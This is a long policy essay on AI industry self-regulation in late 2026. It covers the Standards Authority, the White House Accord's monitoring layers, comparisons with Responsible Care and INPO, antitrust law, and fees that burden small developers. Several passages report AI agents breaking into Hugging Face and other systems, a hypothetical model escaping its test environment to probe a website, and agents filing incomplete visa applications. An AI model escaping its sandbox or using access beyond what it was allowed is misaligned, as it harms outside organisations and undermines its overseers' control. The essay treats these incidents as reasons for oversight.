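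This record supports the worry about lenient verifiers but does not prove it. Nobody has shown that companies chose TRUSTe or Aristotle because they were lenient, and a verifier saves money by being careless even if it has no competitors. The children's programmes also had less room to be lenient than Ball's bodies would, because their guidelines must protect children at least as well as the FTC's rule does. An AI verifier would often judge safety without an agreed standard.

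### Taking the choice away from developers

Ball replies to the objection partly by arguing that reputation matters, because developers hope to sell AI to banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses, which would not be impressed by a certificate from a notoriously lax body. This is plausible for faults that customers can notice but less so for catastrophic risks, since a bank has little reason to pay more for a model from a developer with better safeguards against biological misuse.

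A more promising answer is to keep several verifiers but stop developers from choosing among them. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

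The risk from an AI model is harder to measure than smoke, so rechecking would be harder for an IVO. But random assignment and central payment would work the same way, because they reduce the verifier's fear of losing a client. Anthropic similarly proposed in June 2026 that government fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding so that no evaluator depended on a single developer.

The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, and Congress could add assignment and pooled payment before passing it. IVOs could still compete for their licences by offering better tests, the kind of competition Hadfield and Clark most wanted. Assignment would be difficult in California's voluntary scheme, because a developer that disliked its assigned verifier could choose not to use one.

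## The standards body and the White House accord without a supervisor

Under California's act and the FRONTIER Act, a public official would decide who may verify a developer's safety work. Two other American arrangements from autumn 2026 have no such official. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, on 29 September. The Accord contains safety promises but creates no legal duties. Both arrangements are self-regulation in the strict sense, although officials encouraged them.

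### What the companies have confirmed about the Standards Authority

The three companies have confirmed little except that they are working on a standards body. OpenAI said so on 15 September and traced the idea to Hassabis's July proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis had pointed to that proposal three days earlier, when he endorsed Amodei's essay urging the industry to slow down.

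The details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that The Next Web had not verified this independently. 李 (2026) gives the fullest retelling in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

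In that account, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit independent auditors. It would also spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made. For example, Anthropic has promised to hold back a model in some circumstances until it can make a strong safety case, and a shared definition of a strong safety case would help outsiders judge whether it had kept that promise.

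The working group has not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubt it has the resources and want to add their own tests. The companies also have not explained what the Authority could do to a member that broke its standards.

### Who might lead it, and who could join

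The group has discussed several people for chief executive or chair. They include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies have approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. Others may not know they are being considered.

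Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. But METR tests unreleased models for several developers, so Barnes might advise the body that accredits her own organisation, and Christiano's board seat ties him to one of the founding companies. Few people with their expertise have no such ties. A charter could at least require advisers to disclose their ties and stay out of decisions that affect the organisations involved.

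Membership is also undecided. The Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. According to 李, the group does not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. They might then face rules written by their competitors without their input. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with those laboratories, but his concern about who gets to take part is fair.

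### Why the supervised version stalled

The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but the White House's draft executive order stalled. Unnamed sources give two explanations, which could both be true: the draft lacked support within the administration, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it publicly.

The White House then reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved. If so, the private body may be a first step towards a supervised one. Australia's eSafety Commissioner also asked industry to write the first draft, but she could reject and replace it if it was weak. The White House has not threatened to do the same, so the companies have less reason to propose anything expensive for them.

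### What the Accord asks of its signatories

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It fits on one page. As Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains, each company promises four layers of control:

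- technical controls that monitor models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and attempts to get into other computer systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes them if they do not
- an independent external auditor that assesses the controls and monitoring
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the team and the auditor

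Suppose a model in training escapes its test environment and starts probing someone else's website. The controls should detect this, and the internal team should find out how it happened and close the gap. The auditor later checks whether the detection worked, and both the team and the auditor report to the committee. This sequence is sensible, but the company employs or pays everyone in it, and the reports go no further than its own directors.

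The signatories say only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It could still have a little indirect legal weight, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sometimes treat breaking a public promise as deceiving customers. But the promise would have to be specific, and much of the Accord is general.

On 3 December administration officials met the six companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. According to Reuters (2026), each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it would introduce the technical controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

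The auditors will therefore start about a month before the minimum standards are due. An early start could help if auditors advise on the standards, but a company that has to show progress in January could also ask its auditor to check it against criteria the company chose. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) adds that the signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and that they stressed the need for audit standards. xAI was not a member of the Forum in April. Coordinating through the Forum also leaves the planned Authority's role, if any, unclear.

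### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and gave it 120 days to report, so the report is due around 1 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office.

The report is due a day after the last of the companies' deadlines, so the Force will have little evidence of how well they kept to the Accord. Clayton nevertheless seems to want more than promises. He said in October that the Force was considering mandatory incident reporting and that Americans wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). One case he cited involved Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website during testing.

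Clayton may also permit the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Companies do not need permission to form a private association, so permission from Clayton would matter mainly if it came with something they cannot give themselves, such as official recognition or protection from antitrust law.

### What a charter would add

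A charter would require the Standards Authority to get the supervisor's approval for the rules that matter most to outsiders, including the capability threshold, the terms of admission and the grounds for refusing to accredit an auditor. An excluded developer could appeal to someone who did not work for its competitors. A charter could also specify penalties, though members might leave if the law did not require them to belong.

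The history of accounting standards suggests that recognition can be valuable even when the supervisor writes no rules. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, describes how the accounting profession's own bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 it was replaced by a board whose full-time members had to give up their ties to accounting firms. In 2009 securities regulators gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no power over the standards.

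Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would copy this for AI because he distrusts any regulator whose head the president can dismiss. His example is good, but the SEC had unusual leverage. Foreign companies highly valued access to American investors, so the committee badly wanted the SEC's recognition. An AI supervisor would also need to offer something the largest developers could not do without.

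The Accord has no organisation behind it that a government could charter. The simplest change would be to follow Australia's practice of registering industry codes, and give a public authority power to enforce the Accord. The companies could then no longer weaken the text on their own, and the authority could reject an auditor with close ties to its client. The authority would also need to receive the audit reports, or it would depend on each company's account of its own compliance.

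However, a charter's value depends on its supervisor. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI, now renamed to include "super intelligence", receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. CAISI still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns $1 million, so CAISI's whole budget would pay for ten.

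### How Responsible Care worked out

The chemical industry also tried to regulate itself without a supervisor. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. American companies responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made a condition of membership. A company could avoid the codes by leaving the association. In the early years the programme did not require outside checks on whether members followed them.

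King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used emissions that factories had reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996, weighted by how toxic each chemical was. Because large factories emit more than small ones and some products are dirtier to make, they compared each factory's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business. They then combined the results for each company and compared members of the association with other chemical companies.

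Members tended to be dirtier than comparable non-members, and they improved more slowly after the programme started. Companies were not assigned to the programme at random, so this does not prove that joining made them worse, but it does make it unlikely that the codes greatly reduced their emissions. King and Lenox attributed the result to the lack of explicit penalties, which let companies benefit from the programme's reputation without doing much to meet its codes.

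Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later tried harder to account for which companies chose to join, and they also found a bad result. Members' plants produced about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted air pollution than similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion paper, they found that Responsible Care had cut accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds.

The difference makes sense if companies follow voluntary codes mainly where failure hurts the company itself. An explosion injures a company's own workers and stops production, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. By the same reasoning, AI developers may keep the Accord's promises about agents that break into other companies' systems, since those incidents cause immediate scandal. They have less reason to spend money on dangers that would take years to appear or that nobody could trace to them.

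### Why nuclear operators did better

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded after the accident at Three Mile Island, is the best example of self-regulation without a charter. Rees (1994) explains in *Hostages of Each Other* how INPO gained influence over companies that could, in principle, have ignored it.

About every two years, a team visits each plant for roughly two weeks. It includes INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other companies' plants, who watch operators at work and can spot bad habits that would not appear in the paperwork. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public, which encourages staff to speak openly, but the industry's chief executives see one another's results at a yearly meeting, and few of them want to be at the bottom.

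Insurance adds a financial penalty. The operators' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their INPO ratings when setting premiums. Federal law also makes all operators share the cost of a very large accident at any one of them, up to a limit of more than $100 million per reactor, so each has a financial stake in the others' safety.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a public agency with inspectors at every plant and the power to close one, backs up INPO's peer pressure. INPO needed that power at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, where it had warned the owner about poor management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

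American plants became much more reliable after 1979. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the Commission tightened its own rules in the same period, so nobody can say exactly how much.

### Which of these conditions AI developers share

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's disaster hurts the rest | Yes, after Bhopal | Yes | Probably |
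| Who inspects | Nobody from outside, as a rule | Experts from rival plants and INPO | An auditor that each company hires |
| Insurance penalises poor safety | Not through the programme | Yes | No common insurer |
| What a public regulator can do | Punish breaches of pollution law, but not of the codes | Close a plant | Improvise, for example with export controls |

AI developers clearly meet the first condition, at least in part. When OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face, the incident increased pressure on the whole industry. But a common interest in safety does not ensure that each company will pay for it. Suppose a disaster at any of six developers would cost each of them $10 billion, and one developer could cut its own risk of causing one by five percentage points for $1.5 billion. That developer would not spend the money, because the reduction is worth only $500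 million to it, even though it is worth $3 billion to all six together. Nuclear companies can use INPO and the insurer to make one another spend the money, while Responsible Care mostly relied on goodwill.

AI developers would be easier to monitor than nuclear operators because there are only a handful of them, but they would find peer inspection much harder to accept. Most nuclear companies sold electricity in separate territories, so an engineer from another company could inspect a plant without learning anything that would take away its customers. A visitor from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn some of its most valuable secrets. Independent evaluators with long-term access could do part of the job, though they would not have the same practical knowledge as people who train frontier models every day. Anthropic has committed to giving such evaluators permanent, employee-level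 access.

Insurance may be the most useful feature to copy. Congress could require large developers to carry insurance and share losses above a set amount, which would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety. Insurers would struggle to price an unprecedented catastrophe, but even rough differences in premiums would help if they reflected independent inspections. Without insurance or a regulator that can shut down operations, the Accord resembles Responsible Care more than INPO.

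### When safety cooperation breaks antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements among competitors to fix prices or limit output. They usually judge agreements on technical standards under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

If AI developers agreed on a common test for biological-weapons risk, courts would normally judge the agreement under the rule of reason. An agreement to develop AI more slowly is legally riskier, because competitors would be agreeing to give their customers less. The Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.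 The Court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, and that this argument has to be made to Congress. This is a problem for AI developers, whose main reason for coordinating on pace is that competition makes it too hard for any of them to slow down alone.

Four subscribers seeking to represent paying customers nationwide made much the same case in a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (another name for xAI) and Google on 18 September. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they claim that the companies agreed to slow down when the heads of the other three companies publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees at several laboratories described pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

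The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. They also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs will have trouble proving an agreement if their evidence is mostly public posts, because executives can share an opinion without promising one another anything. Private meetings could be more damaging to the companies. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates the talks to before Amodei's essay, but talks about testing standards did not necessarily cover the pace of development. The plaintiffs must also show what subscribers lost.

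Competitors can also break the law by using standards to exclude a rival. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a standards association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. The Supreme Court refused them immunity. An Authority would invite the same accusation if its founders wrote thresholds that mainly burdened open-weight developers, even if the founders thought open models were more dangerous.

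### The exemptions on offer

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies need not wait for one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Altman is probably right about work on tests and incident reports, but his confidence would be misplaced if the companies discussed release dates or limits on training.

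A waiver from the administration alone would also protect companies less than it seems to. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to sue them over a plan, but private plaintiffs can still sue and collect three times the damages if they win. White House encouragement is not a defence either. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that oil companies were not immune just because officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. These limits matter for the Accord because its signatories promise to "meet regularly to establish standards".

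A 2004 law already provides some protection. Courts must judge a standards organisation's work under the rule of reason, and an organisation that notifies the government in advance is liable only for actual damages. But the law does not protect the companies that take part, and it covers only organisations with open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. A body controlled by three companies would struggle to qualify. The Defense Production Act agreement in Thomas's plan would go further, because that statute gives participating companies a defence in court.

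Public supervision can offer the strongest protection against antitrust claims. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas dealers without giving the dealers a hearing. The Supreme Court allowed the dealers' antitrust claim, partly because the SEC had no power to review that kind of decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court refused to apply antitrust law to the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC supervised them. A chartered AI body could gain similar protection for decisions that its supervisor actually reviews, although Congress would be wise to write this into the statute. That protection would give the largest developers a reason to want a supervisor.

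### What Meta and Nvidia object to

Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. The best case for this position is that nobody yet knows which safety methods work, so a common standard could spread a bad test across the industry. If developers try different methods, one company's mistake need not be repeated by the rest. Meta also has good reason to distrust a body that its competitors designed without it and that might later judge its models.

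Individual responsibility works much less well when a catastrophe causes more damage than any company could pay for. Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause also shows how competition can lead a company to abandon its own standards. Meta did sign the Accord, which leaves each company with its own controls and auditor, so Zuckerberg may accept promises shared with other companies as long as no joint body applies them.

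Huang has publicly objected more to warnings about AI than to standards. He said on 14 September that predictions of human extinction were irresponsible and "not grounded on science". Nvidia sells the chips that developers use, so a slowdown would hurt its business, but he is right that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction the way an insurer estimates the probability of a fire. A standards body that justified every rule by the risk of extinction would be hard to challenge on evidence. Incident reports and checks on test environments can be justified without predicting extinction, because AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems.

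## What fees, membership costs and leadership requirements do to smaller developers

A small developer outside a standards body saves money straight away if it is exempt from the body's duties. But if it is absent from the meetings where members write the rules, it may later have to follow rules that suit its larger rivals.

Small developers that are exempt from safety rules often have little say in them. A start-up below the FRONTIER Act's thresholds need not hire an auditor, so it has little reason to send anyone to argue about what audits should cover. If it grows past the thresholds, it takes on duties that others have defined. Australia's small chatbot companies were worse off, because the codes bound them even though most had played no part in the drafting. Thomas wants the membership criteria for his self-regulatory body to include start-ups that develop new models, so that somebody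 represents their interests. He would accept some cost to those companies in return for giving them a voice.

The term "smaller developer" covers companies with very different problems. A laboratory with little revenue may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, while a company that adapts someone else's model may have a dozen staff and no large computing bill.

### What FINRA charges

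FINRA is the easiest body to examine because it publishes its charges in full. Its *Schedule of Registration and Exam Fees* lists a membership application fee of $7,500 for a firm with up to 10 registered persons, rising in steps to $55,000 for a firm with more than 5,000. A firm with ten registered persons pays $750 per registered person, compared with $10 at a firm with 5,500.

Members then pay a yearly assessment on their gross income. FINRA's *Fee Adjustment Schedule* divides revenue into bands, and each rate applies only to the revenue inside its band. The 2026 rates are as follows.

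| Firm's yearly revenue | Assessment | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $1,200 | 0.60% |
| $1 million | $1,200 | 0.12% |
| $25 million | $45,000 | 0.18% |
| $50 million | $143,000 | 0.29% |
| $1 billion | $676,000 | 0.07% |
| $5 billion | $2.9 million | 0.06% |

The smallest firms pay a high share of their revenue because of the $1,200 minimum, though few would close over that amount. Among firms that pay more than the minimum, those with revenue of around $50 million pay the highest rate, about four times that of a firm with $1 billion, even though the scale is graduated.

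Firms also pay $225 to $245 for each representative. The median firm has 12 representatives, so this charge comes to less than $3,000. If such a firm earned $5 million, the two charges together would equal about 0.23 per cent of its revenue. Fees on trading are additional.

In its filing in the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2024), FINRA said that matching these charges to the cost of supervising each firm is not feasible because its members vary too much in size and business. It also warned that without higher fees its reserves would fall below a year's operating costs by 2027. After a very good year for the markets in 2025, FINRA returned $100 million to its members in March 2026, just as most of the increases were starting. AltsWire's *FINRA Returns $100 Million in Regulatory Fees to Member Firms* reports that the rebate calculation starts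 with the $1,200 minimum assessment, so a firm that paid only that amount should get all of it back. The rebate helps the smallest firms, but they cannot budget for it because it depends on the stock market.

### Why there are fewer small brokers

FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) counts 4,455 member firms at the end of 2011 and 3,184 at the end of 2025, a fall of 29 per cent. Small firms (up to 150 representatives) account for most of the recent loss. They fell from 3,048 to 2,832 between 2021 and 2025, while mid-size firms rose from 185 to 197. Firms are leaving at a slightly lower rate than in 2011, but not enough new firms are joining to replace them. In 2025, 163 firms left and 98 joined.

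Many small brokers blame regulation. *Small B-D Outlook Improves*, an older trade article in Financial Advisor, describes their anger at a rule on auditors. Since 2013, they have had to use auditors approved by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, even if they never hold customers' assets. Some had to find new auditors, and costs rose. Others complain more about enforcement. *Cresap Inc. Comment On Regulatory Notice 25-06* says FINRA spends too much time examining well-intentioned firms with no customer complaints. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports that executives at small firms have long suspected FINRA of targeting businesses that lack the resources to fight back.

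FINRA accepts part of this. In *Four Insights From FINRA's 2026 Industry Snapshot*, Sokobin (2026), FINRA's chief economist, names regulatory costs as one likely cause, alongside competition, the advantages of scale in technology and the difficulty of finding successors for retiring owners. His position gives the admission some weight, but he does not estimate how much each cause contributed.

The main rival explanation is that investment advisers, whom FINRA does not regulate, have been taking over work that brokers used to do. The number of firms registered only as advisers grew from 29,080 in 2016 to 32,263 in 2025, while the number registered as both advisers and brokers fell from 609 to 373. ThinkAdvisor's *Why the Number of BDs Could Drop 20% in 5 Years* (2025) reports that since 2020 the number of large brokers had fallen by about 10 per cent and the number of small ones by 6 per cent.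 If compliance costs were driving firms out, the small ones should have disappeared faster.

That comparison depends heavily on the dates chosen. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of small firms fell by 7 per cent and the number of large firms by 4 per cent, a loss of only six large firms. The two explanations also overlap, because a broker may become an adviser partly to escape FINRA.

In 2020 the SEC's Regulation Best Interest imposed stricter duties on brokers who advise ordinary customers, which provides a rough test of whether stricter rules shrink the industry. Some people expected it to shrink, but Valerie Mirko, a securities lawyer, told ThinkAdvisor (2026) that only a "mild contraction" followed. FINRA's dues are almost certainly too small to explain the longer decline. Fixed compliance costs may explain some of it, but the counts don't distinguish their effect from that of technology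 costs, which also favour large firms.

### What it costs to join an AI body

The Frontier Model Forum does not publish its dues. A copy of its tax filing on the website Siviq records $2 million in membership dues for the year to June 2024. The filing does not break down the total, but if the Forum's four founding companies paid equal shares, each paid $500,000. This is a guess, though it would fit the $500,000 the Forum was still owed at the end of the year.

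A developer with revenue of $20 million would spend 2.5 per cent of it on an annual payment of $500,000. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page requires at least three years of financial support, so the developer would have to commit at least $1.5 million. The Forum might well charge a small newcomer less.

The Frontier Model Forum's capability test is probably the greater obstacle. A member must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. If a developer's best model trails the leaders by a year and a half, it would not meet that definition, however careful the developer was. Members must also have a safety review process that can delay a release, and must support safety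 research, including outside evaluations. These conditions are sensible for a safety forum, but each requires staff.

Members each appoint one director, so a developer that got in would have the same formal vote as Google. The difficulty is getting in.

Almost any company can join the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project that supports open-source software for AI agents, but seats on its governing board depend on dues.

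| Tier | Dues for existing Linux Foundation members | Place on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat each, limited to eight members |
| Gold | $200,000 | May nominate someone for a shared, elected seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | None |
| Associate (approved non-profit, academic and government bodies) | Free | None |

Companies new to the Linux Foundation pay up to $20,000 more. A start-up with 50 staff can join for $10,000, but it cannot buy a guaranteed seat because the foundation lists the top tier as unavailable. According to an April 2026 version of the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page, Platinum members had influence over strategy, the budget and the approval of new projects.

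The foundation does not write safety rules, and Silver members can propose and chair working groups, where much of the technical work happens. But a safety body that copied the foundation's board structure would let its earliest and richest members choose its priorities. It would do well to copy the foundation's practice of counting the employees of a member's ultimate parent company, which prevents a large corporation from joining cheaply through a small subsidiary.

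The AI Alliance charges nothing to join its non-profit community but expects members to contribute time, talent or other resources to at least one project. If an engineer who costs a company $300,000 a year spends one day a week on such a project, the company contributes $60,000 a year in staff time.

### The price of a certificate

A small developer may want proof of good practice more than membership. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage the AI systems it builds or uses. An outside certifier audits the company in two stages, then returns for a smaller check each year while the three-year certificate is valid. The certificate covers the company's procedures, not the safety of any particular model.

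Certifiers usually price each audit by the number of days their auditors need. The equivalent guidance for information-security certificates, ISO/IEC 27006, starts at five auditor-days for an organisation of up to 10 people and reaches 18.5 for one of about 1,000. At an assumed $2,000 a day, the first audit would cost $10,000 for the small organisation and $37,000 for the large one, or $1,000 per person compared with $37.

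Preparing for an audit generally costs far more than the audit. In a study for the European Commission's assessment of its AI law, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A company that already had one for its other products would avoid most of that cost. Established manufacturers therefore start with an advantage over AI start-ups that is unrelated to the safety of their models.

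### Officers, board seats and eminent people

FINRA generally requires a firm to have at least two registered principals, qualified people who supervise the business, although a one-person firm needs only one. The firm must also name a chief compliance officer and people responsible for finance and operations. The main principal examination costs only $235, but the second supervisor's salary might be a significant expense. FINRA lets one person hold several of these posts in a small firm, and many small brokers hire an outside finance principal who works for several firms.

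If one of the safety officers in Thomas's plan earned $1 million, a developer with $20 million in revenue would spend 5 per cent of it on the post. Several small developers could share an officer, but an AI body would find this harder to allow because the officer would see the unreleased models of competing companies. The developers would need strict confidentiality terms, and probably an officer with no stake in any of them.

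India requires a retired judge or similar eminent person to lead a publishers' panel. A rule like this puts the cost on the body instead of on each firm. Suppose a suitable chair costs $100,000 a year. An association with 47 members would pay about $2,100 per member, and one with 11 would pay about $9,100. Either sum would be negligible for frontier developers but a noticeable expense for a separate body of small or open-weight developers. A public authority could help by keeping a list of willing candidates and paying their fees.

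Reserving board seats for small firms costs the body almost nothing. FINRA's small firms elect three governors on a board of 22. These firms make up 89 per cent of the members but employ fewer than a tenth of the representatives, so one can argue that they have too few seats by the first measure or too many by the second. But serving on the board takes time, which a company of 12 people can spare less easily than a bank can.

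### Three developers and a $100 million budget

Suppose a body needs $100 million a year and has three members, with revenues of $70 billion, $65 billion and $20 million. If the members paid equal shares, each would owe $33.3 million, or about 0.05 per cent of revenue for each of the two large developers and 167 per cent for the small one, which could not afford to join.

Dues in proportion to revenue solve that problem. Total revenue is $135.02 billion, so the rate is about 0.07 per cent and the small developer owes roughly $14,800. But it also has to comply with the rules. Let t be the dues rate, R the developer's revenue and c a fixed compliance cost, for things like running the required tests and writing the reports. The burden as a share of revenue is

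t + c/R

Assume that c is $2 million for every member.

| Revenue | Proportional dues | Dues as a share of revenue | Dues plus compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 billion | $51.8 million | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| $65 billion | $48.1 million | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| $20 million | $14,800 | 0.07% | 10.07% |

Lowering the dues rate t does almost nothing for the small developer. If the body waived its dues, the developer's burden would fall only from 10.07 to 10 per cent. To reduce the burden to 1 per cent, the body would have to cut the developer's compliance cost from $2 million to about $185,000. A body that offers start-ups low dues may therefore be reducing only the smallest part of their costs.

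Proportional dues also make the body dependent on its largest payers. The two big developers provide 99.99 per cent of the money here. If the largest left a voluntary body, the other would have to pay almost $100 million, twice its previous bill, to maintain the budget. It would more likely demand cuts or leave too, and the body's staff would know this whenever they examined either company. Multi-year commitments, like those in the Forum's terms and Britain's press Charter, make the threat of departure less immediate but do not remove it.

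### What studies of compliance costs have found

The example assumes that compliance costs the same whatever a company's size. In a survey of American community banks analysed in *Scale Matters* (Dahl, Meyer and Neely, 2016), banks with less than $100 million in assets reported spending an average of 8.7 per cent of their non-interest expenses on compliance, compared with 2.9 per cent for banks with $1 billion to $10 billion.

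The smallest banks had about three times the burden, but banks in the top group were at least ten times as large. If the cost were entirely fixed, the gap in burden would have been much wider, so a good deal of the cost must rise with a bank's size. The banks also estimated their own costs, and they have reason to estimate high.

A broader study, *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023), found instead that the share of wages spent on complying with regulation was highest in workplaces with around 500 employees and lower in both smaller and larger ones. The average share between 2002 and 2014 was 1.34 per cent. The study calculated these figures from data on the occupations in each workplace and the tasks those jobs involve, rather than from companies' own estimates.

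Exemptions for small businesses probably explain part of the lower share among the smallest firms, though some may also comply less. The study counts only labour, so it misses fees paid to outside auditors and lawyers, on whom small firms rely more. Even so, it is good evidence that small companies do not always carry the heaviest burden, and that medium-sized ones can suffer when they are too large for exemptions but too small to benefit from scale.

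Customers can also shift business towards large companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites when the European Union began enforcing its data protection regulation in 2018. A week later, websites were using 15 per cent fewer suppliers for visitors from the Union. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Most of these changes had faded by the end of the year, but they lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

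If hospitals and banks began to treat membership of an AI body as a sign of safety, small developers outside it could lose sales in the same way, even if the law didn't require them to join. None of these studies covers AI developers. Their costs may vary less with size than a bank's do, because testing a model for biological risk takes much the same work whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million.

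### Are these costs small beside training?

Thomas replies that "any participation costs pale beside frontier-scale compute". This is largely right for the companies he has in mind. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations, his threshold for membership, would need about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. The $2 million compliance cost in the example is 10 per cent of the small developer's revenue but only 1.4 per cent of that training bill, so investors willing to fund the training run can also fund the safety tests.

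But the reply applies only to companies that train models on this scale, and a fixed threshold will include poorer companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing fell by 30 per cent a year, the same run would cost about $48 million after three years, and $2 million would be 4 per cent of that cost. Equal dues of $33.3 million would be a serious expense even now, at almost a quarter of the current training cost.

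It also leaves out delay. Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter, argues that a large company can keep a scarce assessor on retainer while a laboratory of 12 engineers runs out of money waiting for one. If those engineers cost $1 million each a year, a three-month wait costs $3 million in pay alone, more than the assumed cost of compliance. The FRONTIER Act would not require such a laboratory to hire a licensed verifier, but the laboratory could still have trouble finding an outside assessor if the largest developers booked most of the competent ones.

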